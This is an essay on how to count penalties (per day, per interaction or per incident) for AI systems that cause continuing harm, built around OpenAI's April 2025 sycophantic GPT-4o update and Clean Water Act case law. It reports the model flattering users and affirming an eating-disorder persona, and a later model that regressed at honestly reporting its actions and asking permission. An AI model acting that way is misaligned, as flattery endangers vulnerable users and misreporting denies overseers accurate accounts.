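# Penalty design for AI systems that cause harm for as long as they run

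## Harms that continue while an AI system runs

A regulator or court can often make a company pay a penalty for breaking a rule. The amount is fairly simple to work out if the breach was a single event. It is harder if the breach lasted for weeks, because the amount then depends on whether the penalty is charged for each day, for each person affected, or for the episode as a whole. AI systems in constant use can fail over long periods like this, and the choice of what to count may affect how a company monitors its system and responds to faults it finds.

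An AI assistant that gives dangerous advice in a small share of its conversations causes ongoing harm. Most users never see the fault, and the assistant keeps giving bad answers until someone changes the system. A penalty can therefore still limit the damage from the fault, provided the company expects to pay more the longer it waits to fix it. A car crash, by contrast, is over by the time investigators arrive, so a penalty can only influence what the company does before the next one.

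Even a small share of a large AI system's users can be many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) applies these rates to 900 million weekly users and over 20 billion weekly messages, and gets 630,000 users and 2 million messages a week. These figures measure apparent distress, not bad answers, and OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. They still indicate how many people a fault could reach even if it appeared only in conversations of this kind.

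### The four moments of a failure

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they were mistaken or at risk. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

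A failure like this has four moments: onset, when the harm begins; detection, when the company notices; containment, when the harm stops; and repair, when the company removes the cause. Who controls each moment depends on whether the company that runs the system for users (the deployer) also built the model (the developer), as OpenAI did in this case.

The harm began with the update's release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer post-mortem published on May 2, says the rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert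 testers had said before launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

A developer can prevent an onset of this kind by not releasing the model. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Pearl's (2026) *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*. A deployer that rents its model from another firm has less control, because an update from the developer may introduce a fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that responsibility may be split among the model maker, the cloud provider,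 the company that customized and deployed the system, and the user who gave it a task.

By OpenAI's account, it detected the problem on Sunday, April 27, after staff had monitored early usage and feedback for two days. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that users complained right away. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They also found that in March, a month before the update, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A law that counts time from when the company "knows" would have to specify whether knowledge began with the emails, the testers' doubts, the first complaints or the Sunday decision.

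The deployer also influences detection by deciding what to search for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In the trial before launch, users preferred the sycophantic version and were more likely to come back to it daily. A company that watched only these ordinary business measures would have mistaken the fault for an improvement, and would have earned money from it for as long as that version ran.

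Containment depends mostly on the deployer, since only the deployer can change what users receive. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was a patch, a change meant to remove a fault while the system keeps running, but it only softened the effects. On Monday OpenAI began a rollback, the return of a running system to an earlier version, or the switching off of a feature, to stop harm at once. The rollback took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and Altman promised it to paying users later on Tuesday, April 29, according to The Decoder (2025).

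Developers can roll a chatbot back to an old version fairly easily, but this is harder with an agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers test rollback in advance as a full recovery procedure, because they may have to restore the agent's stored memory and make up for changes it has made in outside systems. Some of those changes are irreversible, as are the effects of advice that a user has already followed.

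Fixing the problem took far longer than containing it. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too; Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default in August 2025, and an October update improved how ChatGPT handled users in distress. According to OpenAI, clinicians who compared answers to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the October model than from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was still available then, because OpenAI had restored access after some paying users objected to losing it. OpenAI (2026) set GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026.

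How long the failure lasted depends on how the violation is defined. If the violation was the April update, it lasted less than a week. If it was offering a default chatbot that validated users too readily, it began no later than March and continued into August. A rollback can end the first violation without ending the second. Both definitions are reasonable, but a penalty that grows each day would be many times larger under the broader one.

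A company's conduct while its system is causing harm plausibly affects how long people remain exposed. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that the way organizations monitor their systems, report problems and react to outside pressure determines how long the harm from a technical fault lasts. They add that public denial can prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need. They base this argument on theories of system safety and crisis communication. Their data, 9,705 entries from three AI incident repositories, show which responses the media reported but not which ones shortened the harm.

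In December 2025 a group of US state Attorneys General (2025) told thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, that they are responsible for continuing to monitor their products for harmful outputs after release and for remedying them. They asked for public logs of incidents, published response times (such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs), direct notice to users who had been exposed, and recall of products whose dangerous outputs a company cannot stop. The letter creates no new legal duty, but its signatories enforce the consumer protection laws that they said the companies may have violated.

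### Three ways of counting

A per-day penalty grows with each day a violation lasts. A per-interaction penalty grows with each unlawful use, output, call or affected person. A per-incident penalty is one penalty for the whole event, however long it lasts.

A hypothetical penalty for the April 2025 update shows how far apart the three counting methods can be. Suppose that releasing the update had been a violation, and that the penalty was $50,000 per violation. The total would be $50,000 if the law counted one incident, and $300,000 if it counted each calendar day from April 24 to April 29. If the law counted interactions, and one in a million of the 500 million weekly users received one unlawful answer each, there would be 500 violations and a total of $25 million. That total would be several times higher if each of those users had received several unlawful messages and the law counted every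 one. A legislature could also set a per-incident penalty of $25 million, but the three methods would still differ in how the total grows while the fault continues.

The $50,000 figure comes from real litigation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate but coordinated lawsuits that eight state attorneys general announced against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The suits seek fines of up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). A statutory maximum caps the fine for each violation. The total penalty depends on how many violations the court finds and how much it fines for each, so it can be a small fraction of the figure that headlines reach by multiplying the maximum by the number of users.

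### Penalties, compensation and orders

A penalty punishes or deters and usually goes to the state, while compensation goes to the people harmed and depends on what they lost. A company can face both over the same conduct. Alongside the state lawsuits, OpenAI is defending private mental health cases over ChatGPT. A court has coordinated the private cases into one proceeding in California.

Compensation seems to be rare, at least in public. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 AI incidents that volunteers recorded in a public repository before December 2024. In 51% of them the responsible party made some kind of statement. Only 6% mentioned compensation, and in 4% the company discontinued a product or feature. A language model classified the cases and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. The repository relies on news reports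 and will miss private settlements and quiet fixes, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, it would be unwise to assume that payments to victims already give companies a strong reason to act quickly.

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for each day it disobeys an order past the deadline. Its purpose is to compel compliance, while a punitive fine punishes a past breach. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI on April 28, 2025, to withdraw the update by the end of April 30, with a daily payment after that, OpenAI would have owed nothing, because it finished its rollback before the deadline. Yet the update had already been reaching users for days, and a punitive per-day fine could have covered those days. Both penalties can be set as an amount per day, but a periodic payment gives a company no reason to find a fault that no regulator has noticed yet.

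### The expected penalty

The expected penalty is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance that the company will have to pay it. A $10 million fine that a company has a one-in-ten chance of paying therefore matters about as much to the company as a $1 million fine it is sure to pay.

Larger fines may not always make up for weak detection. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) simulates people who cheat an automated screening system. Frequent checks with mild punishment deterred the same cheats as rare checks with harsh punishment whenever the product of check frequency and punishment severity was equal, but society as a whole did best with a mix between the two extremes. The simulation covers individuals, so it does not measure how companies respond to fines.

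A deployer can also change the chance of detection. Regulators have less to find if it keeps few records and runs few tests, and publishing a candid account of a failure gives them evidence. The Attorneys General cited OpenAI's post-mortem in their December 2025 letter as an admission that sycophancy raises safety concerns. TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety* reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed documents from OpenAI on a long list of subjects, including model sycophancy. A lawyer advising the next company in OpenAI's position would notice that the letter and subpoena followed the post-mortem. However, nothing public shows that the post-mortem prompted the subpoena, and complaints and lawsuits had given the states plenty of other reasons to investigate.

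The central question in designing these penalties is therefore which structure leads a company to look for harm, stop it quickly and report it. A penalty steep enough to make each further day of harm expensive can also discourage the company from admitting how many days have already passed.

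## How each way of counting changes what a deployer does

Suppose an AI assistant handles 200,000 conversations a day. After an update, 0.5% of them, or 1,000 a day, cause harm valued at $50 on average, so the fault costs users $50,000 a day. We can use this hypothetical failure to compare the three ways of counting.

The deployer detects the fault after ten days and can either roll back the update or patch it. An immediate rollback costs the deployer $300,000 in lost revenue, engineering time and lost benefits of the update. A patch costs it only $20,000 but takes eight more days, during which the faulty version does another $400,000 of harm. From detection onward, the rollback costs society $300,000 and the patch costs $420,000, so the rollback is better by $120,000. But a deployer that pays nothing for the harm would save $280,000 by patching.

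Penalties of $500,000 per incident, $50,000 per day, and $50 per harmful interaction all come to $500,000 for a fault that runs for ten days and causes 10,000 harmful interactions. A deployer that detects the fault on the tenth day and rolls back immediately owes the same amount under all three. The amounts differ only if it waits.

Under the per-incident penalty, the deployer owes $500,000 whatever it does next. Its total cost is $800,000 if it rolls back and $520,000 if it patches, so it patches. A larger penalty would not change this, because a deployer that owed $5 million either way would still save $280,000 by patching.

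Under the per-day penalty, eight more days add $400,000. This brings the cost of patching to $420,000 from detection onward, against $300,000 for the rollback, so the deployer rolls back. The per-interaction penalty has the same result, because patching would allow 8,000 more harmful conversations at $50 each.

### The marginal penalty

The deployer's choice depends on the marginal penalty, which is the extra penalty it expects from letting the harm run one more day. The penalty it already owes at detection doesn't affect the choice, because no response can reduce that penalty.

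Let p be the chance that the deployer has to pay, and let the marginal penalty be the expected penalty added by one more day of the fault. A per-incident penalty of F has an expected cost of p × F however long the fault lasts, so its marginal penalty is zero. A per-day penalty of D has an expected cost of p × D × T after T days, so its marginal penalty is p × D. A per-interaction penalty of r has a marginal penalty of p × r × n, where n is the number of harmful interactions that day. If payment is certain, the marginal penalties in the example are $0, $50,000 and $50,000, respectively. Patching takes eight days and costs the deployer $280,000 less than rolling back, so the deployer will patch if the marginal penalty is below $35,000 a day and roll back if it is above.

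The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker treats offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain from an offense with what they could gain by spending their time and resources elsewhere. If the authorities catch every offender, the best fine in Becker's model equals the extra harm an offense causes plus the extra cost of catching the offender. Anyone who still offends must then gain more than everyone else loses. Becker accepts that such a fine works like a price, and mentions a comic strip in which a sign on a police car lists a fine of $5 for every mile over the speed limit and invites drivers to choose a speed they can afford.

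A severe penalty can fail to limit harm if it is the same for small and large offenses. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and "had just as well take $5,000." Stigler calls the missing incentive marginal deterrence. A deployer that owes a flat $500,000 also lacks this incentive once the harm begins, because letting the harm continue does not increase the penalty.

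*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of this literature, traces the idea to Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. Its example is a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm per gallon. If the expected fine is $100 for dumping one gallon and $500 for dumping five, the polluter has the right incentive at every gallon. The model's per-interaction penalty applies the same rule to conversations.

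Shavell extended this argument in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), finding that penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among several harmful acts than when they choose only whether to commit one. A steeper scale moves those who will offend anyway toward the lesser offense. A deployer already running a faulty update is in a similar position, since it can no longer avoid the violation but can still shorten it. Shavell's result assumes that the authority is equally likely to catch each act. If the authority can set its enforcement effort separately for each act, the best penalties are the same for every act. Setting effort separately seems hard for AI faults, at least while regulators learn of them mainly from complaints and news reports.

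The marginal penalty need not always equal the marginal harm. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) studies people who choose how far to take an activity, much as a deployer chooses how long to let a fault run. It finds that the marginal expected penalty should be lower than the marginal harm for less harmful acts, and that the law should allow some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the penalty could be higher or lower than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. This gives some support to a daily rate that starts low and rises.

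The marginal penalty under a per-incident rule is also above zero if the authority is more likely to notice a longer failure. Stigler notes that if each offense has a chance p of detection, the chance of at least one detection over n offenses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each harmful conversation has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a complaint that leads to a penalty, the chance of a penalty is about 63% after ten days and 83% after eighteen. Patching raises the expected per-incident penalty by about $101,000, still much less than the $280,000 that the deployer saves.

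### The chance of escaping a penalty

The per-day penalty leads to a rollback only if the deployer thinks it will probably have to pay. Suppose it puts the chance of paying at one in four. The expected penalty for each extra day falls from $50,000 to $12,500, so eight more days add $100,000. Patching then costs $120,000 in total, against $300,000 for the rollback, so a deployer facing the per-day penalty patches too. A deployer facing a penalty of $50 per interaction would do the same.

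Multiplying the rate by four restores the original incentive. At $200,000 per day, or $200 per harmful interaction, a one-in-four chance of paying gives an expected penalty of $50,000 a day, and the deployer rolls back. This follows the standard rule for setting a fine when some violators escape, which is to divide the harm by the chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham with the formula. Their *Punitive Damages* (1998) applies the same reasoning to private lawsuits, arguing that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

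The chance that a deployer pays depends on several steps. An authority might learn of half of all faults and win a penalty in half of the cases it investigates, which again makes the chance one in four. Polinsky and Shavell show that the fine should then also cover the cost of enforcement. The authority divides the cost of the investigation by the chance that it succeeds, then adds the cost of collecting the fine. If an investigation costs $100,000 whether the fault lasted two days or twenty, and half of investigations succeed, the deployer should owe $200,000 per case on top of the daily amount. Even a theory that favors charging for each unit of harm can therefore justify some fixed charge per incident.

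The authority may not need the full multiplier. In the example, with a one-in-four chance of detection, any rate above $140,000 a day leads to a rollback because the expected amount exceeds $35,000. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the best expected fine is usually somewhat below the harm, because enforcement costs money and the last few violators it deters would have gained almost as much as the harm they caused. But an authority would have to know the deployer's private costs to find the $35,000 threshold, whereas dividing the harm by the chance of detection requires knowing only those two quantities.

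The chance of detection is also hard to estimate, especially because it varies from fault to fault. Users post screenshots of a chatbot that insults them, but they may never notice one that gives slightly worse financial advice to older people. If the authority multiplies every penalty by four because it catches a quarter of faults on average, it will overcharge for obvious faults and undercharge for hidden ones.

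Overcharging can push a deployer into a fix that costs society more. Suppose that the penalty is certain, the rate is $200,000 a day and a rollback would cost $1 million because hospitals depend on the new version. A patch would cost society only $420,000, but the deployer would face $1.6 million in penalties if it patched. It therefore rolls back, which costs society $580,000 more than the patch would have.

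Actual penalties may more often be too low. Polinsky and Shavell cite 1989 research by Cohen that found monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm the corporations caused. Cohen did not count restitution, civil penalties or private lawsuits, so the full cost to the companies was higher. If an AI deployer expected to pay a third of the harm in the example, its marginal penalty would be about $16,500 a day, and it would patch the system.

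The literature disagrees on whether to raise penalties or improve detection. Polinsky and Shavell think governments could often double fines and spend less on catching violators, with no loss of deterrence. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, lean toward better detection. They warn that companies may treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that a large fine may deter only if detection is reasonably likely. Citing a review of deterrence research, they write that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity, and infer that investing in monitoring and detection may do more for AI governance than raising statutory penalties.

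The disagreement is partly about how offenders respond to risk. The deployer in the model cares only about the expected penalty. Becker points out that if offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in punishment, they must prefer risk over the relevant range. Becker's evidence comes from felonies such as robbery and burglary, and it is unclear how far it applies to companies with legal departments. If companies discount unlikely penalties, a multiplier of four would be too small in the example.

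An authority that detects a fault on the third day can also tell the deployer while most of the harm is still avoidable. A larger fine a year later affects only what deployers expect next time. I think this is the better argument for spending on detection when the harm is continuous.

### Partial containment

A deployer can often reduce the harm without ending it. Suppose that for $100,000 it can divert 90% of conversations to the older version while it works on the patch, leaving the new version to customers who need its features. Harmful conversations fall from 1,000 to 100 a day, and the harm over eight days falls from $400,000 to $40,000. Adding $100,000 for the diversion and $20,000 for the patch brings the total cost to $160,000, which makes this the best of the three options for society.

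The table gives the costs from detection onward if the deployer is certain to pay. It omits penalties that the deployer already owes.

| Response | Cost to society | Deployer's cost, per incident | Deployer's cost, per day | Deployer's cost, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Patch only | $420,000 | $20,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Divert 90% and patch | $160,000 | $120,000 | $520,000 | $160,000 |

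The per-interaction deployer diverts traffic, because its penalty falls along with the harm. The per-day deployer still rolls back. Diversion would remove nine-tenths of the harm, but each of the eight days would still count as a full day of violation, so it would cost $100,000 more than patching alone without reducing the penalty. The per-incident deployer still only patches.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt as a partial measure on the evening before it began rolling the model back. Under a per-interaction penalty, OpenAI would have owed less if the change reduced harmful answers at all that night, but under a per-day penalty it would have owed less only if the change ended the violation.

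A per-day penalty also doesn't vary with the size of the deployer. If an assistant had ten times as many conversations and ten times the costs, it would cause $500,000 of harm a day, and its deployer would pay $3 million for a rollback or $200,000 for a patch. With a penalty of $50,000 a day, patching would cost this deployer $600,000 in total, so it would patch and allow $4 million of further harm. A per-interaction penalty of $50 would raise the cost of patching to $4.2 million, so the deployer would roll back instead. For a deployer a tenth of the original size, the same daily rate would be ten times the daily harm. A legislature could scale the daily rate to the number of people affected, but the penalty would then be close to a per-interaction penalty.

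### Finding the fault sooner, or preventing it

The way of counting also affects how much a deployer will spend before it knows of any fault. Suppose a monitor, such as a second AI model that grades a sample of conversations, cuts detection time from ten days to two. The whole response then happens eight days sooner, which prevents $400,000 of harm per fault.

If the deployer is certain to pay, the monitor saves it $400,000 per fault under either the per-day or the per-interaction penalty. With one such fault every two years, the deployer could justify spending up to $200,000 a year on the monitor. If the chance of paying is one in four and no multiplier applies, that falls to $50,000 a year. Under the per-incident penalty, the monitor saves nothing because the deployer owes the full $500,000 from the first day. These figures assume that the monitor's records do not make a penalty more likely.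 If they do, a self-report discount could partly offset the added risk.

Per-incident penalties still reward prevention, since a deployer can avoid the whole $500,000 by never releasing the fault. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that chooses its precautions to minimize their cost plus the expected fine. If the fine equals the harm, the company takes the precautions that minimize the total cost to society.

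Suppose a test before release would lower the chance of a faulty update from 10% to 5%. Under the per-incident penalty, a fault costs the deployer $520,000, including the patch, so the test is worth $26,000 per update. Under the per-day penalty, a fault that the deployer finds after ten days costs it $800,000, including the rollback, so the test is worth $40,000.

The per-incident figure is too low. A deployer that patches lets the fault run for eighteen days, which does $900,000 of harm, so the test is worth $46,000 to society once the cost of the patch is included. Raising the penalty to $900,000 per incident would correct the incentive to test but not the response to a fault that got through, because the deployer would still patch.

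Monitoring and testing can partly replace each other. With the monitor, a fault lasts two days and costs the per-day deployer $100,000 in penalties and $300,000 for the rollback, so the test is worth only $20,000 per update. This lower value is reasonable because a fault that ends after two days also does less harm. The per-incident deployer has the same reason to test with or without the monitor. A large charge per incident may therefore be more useful for faults that do most of their damage in the first hours, before any monitor could respond.

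### Measuring the harm

The per-interaction penalty performs best in the model partly because the model assumes that someone can count the harmful conversations and put a price on them. A real deployer would have to estimate the count. In a random sample of 2,000 conversations, it should expect to find ten harmful ones, but by chance alone it could easily find anywhere from about four to sixteen, which would put the estimated harm between $20,000 and $80,000 a day. A sample of 100,000 would narrow the range to roughly 9% either side of the true figure, if the reviewers could recognize harm.

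Random errors of this kind may not matter much. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, the law professor argues that making AI companies pay for the harm they cause should lead them to take the right amount of precaution. Weil thinks juries would not have to calculate that harm exactly, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. Weil was discussing damages for catastrophic risks, but the argument also applies to an estimated count of conversations.

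A consistent error in valuing harm can change what a deployer does. If the law values a harmful conversation at $30 when the true figure is $50, the marginal penalty is $30,000 a day. That is below the $35,000 threshold, so a deployer choosing between a rollback and a patch will patch.

A flat penalty per interaction can also lead a deployer to choose the wrong safeguard, even when it equals the average harm. Suppose that of the 1,000 harmful conversations, ten do $4,010 of harm each and the other 990 do $10 each, for the same total of $50,000 a day. One filter would stop the ten severe cases and prevent $40,100 of harm a day. Another would stop half of the mild ones and prevent $4,950. At $50 per interaction, the first filter saves the deployer $500 a day in penalties and the second saves it $24,750. A deployer that can afford only one will choose the second, which prevents far less harm.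 To avoid this, the penalty would have to depend on severity, which is harder to measure than the number of interactions.

The authority could instead penalize only deployers that respond badly, for example by failing to roll back within a day of detection. A deployer that met the deadline would owe nothing, and the authority would not have to value each conversation. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, the drawback of such fault-based rules is that the authority must know what good conduct is, which here means knowing the cost of each possible response. Requiring a rollback would rule out the cheaper diversion. Deployers that always complied would also pay nothing for the harm before detection, so they might release risky updates too often.

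### Whether companies respond as the model assumes

Fines fall on companies, but the decision to roll back may belong to a product manager whose bonus depends on usage. Polinsky and Shavell argue that fining the company should be enough in principle, because the company can monitor its staff and write contracts that give them the right incentives. They add that this has limits, since a company can do little more to employees than cut their pay or dismiss them. A daily penalty may therefore do little in the first few days of a failure if the people who see the early complaints have no reason to report them to their managers.

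The deployer must also know what it risks. Polinsky and Shavell note that behavior depends on the perceived chance and size of a penalty, and that people may take a year or more to notice a change in enforcement. If the true chance of paying is one in four but the deployer believes it is one in ten, the daily rate would have to be $500,000 instead of $200,000 for the deployer to expect an average penalty of $50,000 a day.

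Settlements can weaken the incentive too. Companies settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and Polinsky and Shavell warn that the sums may reflect the harm less closely than a court's penalty would. If deployers expect the same lump sum for a short failure as for a long one, a per-day penalty will in practice work like a per-incident one.

Mistakes by the authority have a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence falls both when guilty parties escape and when innocent ones pay, because each reduces the difference between the expected penalties for breaking the law and for obeying it. A deployer that rolls back might still face penalties afterward if the authority decides that the older version is faulty too. In the model, a rollback normally avoids eight days of penalties, which saves $400,000. If the chance of paying for those days anyway is above 30%, the expected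 saving drops below $280,000 and the deployer patches instead. The risk is realistic, since the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic.

### Harm from a hasty rollback

Another assumption in the model is that a rollback harms only the deployer. In practice, the older version may contain security flaws that the update fixed, or give worse answers to the 199,000 people a day whose conversations were going well. The deployer's $300,000 includes some of this harm, because dissatisfied customers leave, but it excludes harm that does not affect revenue.

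Even small losses like these could change the result. The rollback beats the patch by $120,000, and the assistant handles 1.6 million conversations over the eight days, so the advantage would disappear if the older version were worse by an average of 7.5 cents per conversation in ways that cost the deployer nothing. If the loss were any greater, the patch would be better for society, but a deployer choosing between the two would still roll back under the per-day and per-interaction penalties, which apply to harmful answers and not to the loss of useful ones.

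## Counting by the day in environmental law

In the example of the faulty assistant, the deployer knew exactly how many days it would have to pay for, but in practice companies and authorities often dispute the number. US courts have settled these disputes over factories and power plants since the 1970s, because the main pollution statutes set penalties by the day and most plants run every day. The number depends largely on whether a court finds a continuing violation, which is a breach that the law treats as renewed each day until it ends.

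### The statutory text

Permits under the Clean Water Act limit how much of each pollutant a plant may discharge. A company that breaks its permit faces a civil penalty "not to exceed $25,000 per day for each violation" under section 309(d). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the act, reproduces that section in *Clean Water Act Section 309*. Section 113(b) of the Clean Air Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the same maximum for air pollution in almost the same words.

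Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to $68,445 under the Clean Water Act and $124,426 under the Clean Air Act, according to eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. These figures date from January 2025. Agencies normally raise them every year, but a government shutdown left statisticians without the October 2025 price data that the formula requires. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

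The wording of a daily penalty can determine whether it applies once per day or separately to each violation. The Clean Water Act originally set a maximum of $10,000 "per day of such violation." An Ohio federal court read this as a limit on the whole day, however many violations it contained, and thought $10,000 a day enough to deter even the largest companies, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Detrex Chemical Industries, Inc* (1975). In 1987, Congress changed the wording to "per day for each violation." EPA (1987) concluded in guidance issued that year that each violation carries its own daily penalty. A plant that exceeds its limits for three pollutants over ten days can therefore owe thirty daily penalties. A deployer whose AI assistant breached three duties for ten days could owe the same number under a similarly worded AI law.

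Under the Clean Water Act, a "single operational upset" that breaches several pollutant limits at once counts as one violation. As worded, the rule stops the penalty from being multiplied by the number of pollutants, but not by the number of days. A faulty AI update that breaches several duties at once would be a close parallel.

EPA can also impose penalties without going to court, but the statutes then cap the total. Under the Clean Air Act, it may charge up to $59,114 a day and $472,901 in all, unless it and the Attorney General agree that a larger case is suitable for this process. At the top rate, the total reaches the cap after eight days, and further days of violation add nothing to the penalty. EPA can avoid this cap by suing.

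### Averages and missing records

When a permit limit applies to a whole month, it is not obvious how many days of violation a breach involves. In the early 1980s, a Virginia meatpacking plant owned by Gwaltney of Smithfield repeatedly discharged too much chlorine and nitrogen into the Pagan River. Its permit set daily limits and monthly average limits, which were generally about half as high. The trial judge counted each monthly breach as a violation on every day of the month. Twenty-two monthly breaches came to 653 days, and thirteen breaches of daily limits in other months brought the total to 666. At $10,000 a day, the maximum penalty was $6.66 million, and the judge imposed $1,285,322.

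Gwaltney argued that breaching a monthly limit should count as one day of violation. Writing for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Winter (1986) rejected this in *Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* by comparing two plants. One discharges just under its daily limit every day, which puts it far over its monthly limit, and the other discharges just over its daily limit every day. They pollute almost equally, but under Gwaltney's method the maximum penalty for the month would be $10,000 for the first plant and $300,000 for the second.

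Gwaltney's counterexample was a plant that discharges 98% of its monthly average limit on 29 days and 180% on one. Its average is just over the limit, so it would face thirty days of penalties because of one bad day. Winter answered that the count of days sets only the maximum penalty, and that a judge could charge such a plant much less.

Kravitch (1990), in *Atlantic States Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Tyson Foods, Inc*, adopted this method for the Eleventh Circuit, but refused to penalize a company twice when the same pollutant exceeded both its daily and monthly limits. In the Third Circuit, Judge Becker (2004), in *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation*, treated the full month as an upper bound and let trial judges choose a lower count. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States ex rel. EPA v. Hill Petroleum Co* (1987), a Louisiana court had instead held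 in 1986 that breaching a quarterly average for lead in fuel was a single day of violation, although EPA counted ninety. The penalty in that case was a mandatory $10,000 a day, so the judge could not have offset a high count with a low daily rate.

Counting the whole month can weaken the reason to act quickly. Suppose an AI law allowed harmful answers in at most 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations each month, and a deployer finds by the tenth day that it has used up the month's allowance. If a breach counts as thirty days whatever happens next, a rollback on the eleventh day does not reduce the maximum penalty for that month. Continuing to run the harmful version for the rest of the month adds nothing to the penalty, unless the judge would take a rollback into account.

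Permit holders must measure and report their own discharges, and plaintiffs use the reports as evidence. Gwaltney's reports showed thirteen breaches of daily limits, but not whether they occurred on thirteen different days or as few as seven. The court presumed thirteen days because only the company had records that could prove otherwise.

A company that files no reports can face a larger penalty than one that does. Environmental Law Reporter (1987) describes a defendant that could not prove it had met its quarterly limits because it had not filed its quarterly reports. The court treated it as in violation for the entire three-year period. That made the maximum penalty $9.77 million, and the court imposed a tenth of it, $977,000. The company was Simkins Industries, which ran a paper mill in Maryland, and an appeals court upheld the penalty, according to a Justice Department brief.

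A rule like this removes much of the advantage of keeping few records. But it works only if the law already requires companies to monitor, because a court could hardly hold missing reports against a company that never had to file them.

Courts can also discourage careful monitoring by treating reports too strictly. Allegheny Ludlum, a Pennsylvania steelmaker, reported excessive zinc in its discharges and later blamed the readings on a contaminated chemical in its own laboratory. The government wanted to hold the company to its reports, arguing that otherwise companies would benefit from sloppy laboratory work. Judge Becker allowed the company to try to prove the error, because the penalty was for unlawful discharges, not inaccurate reports. An AI model that grades conversations will also raise false alarms. If every alarm counted as an admission, deployers would have a reason to choose less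 sensitive graders.

### When a violation is over

Outsiders often cannot tell how long a violation lasted. Section 113(e)(2) of the Clean Air Act addresses this with a presumption that some violations continue. It applies when EPA or a state agency has notified the company of a violation and the plaintiff makes an initial showing that the violation probably continued or recurred after the notice. The court then counts the day of the notice and every later day until the company establishes continuous compliance, except any day on which the company proves that no violation occurred.

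Suppose an AI law had the same clause and a penalty of $50,000 a day. An authority notifies a deployer of a fault on day 10, and the deployer rolls back on day 12 but does not test the restored version until day 40. If the deployer cannot show that the fault was absent between the rollback and the test, it could owe for 28 more days, or $1.4 million. The clause therefore gives a deployer a reason to check that a rollback worked. It gives less reason to look for faults before any notice arrives, since the plaintiff must still prove any violations on the earlier days.

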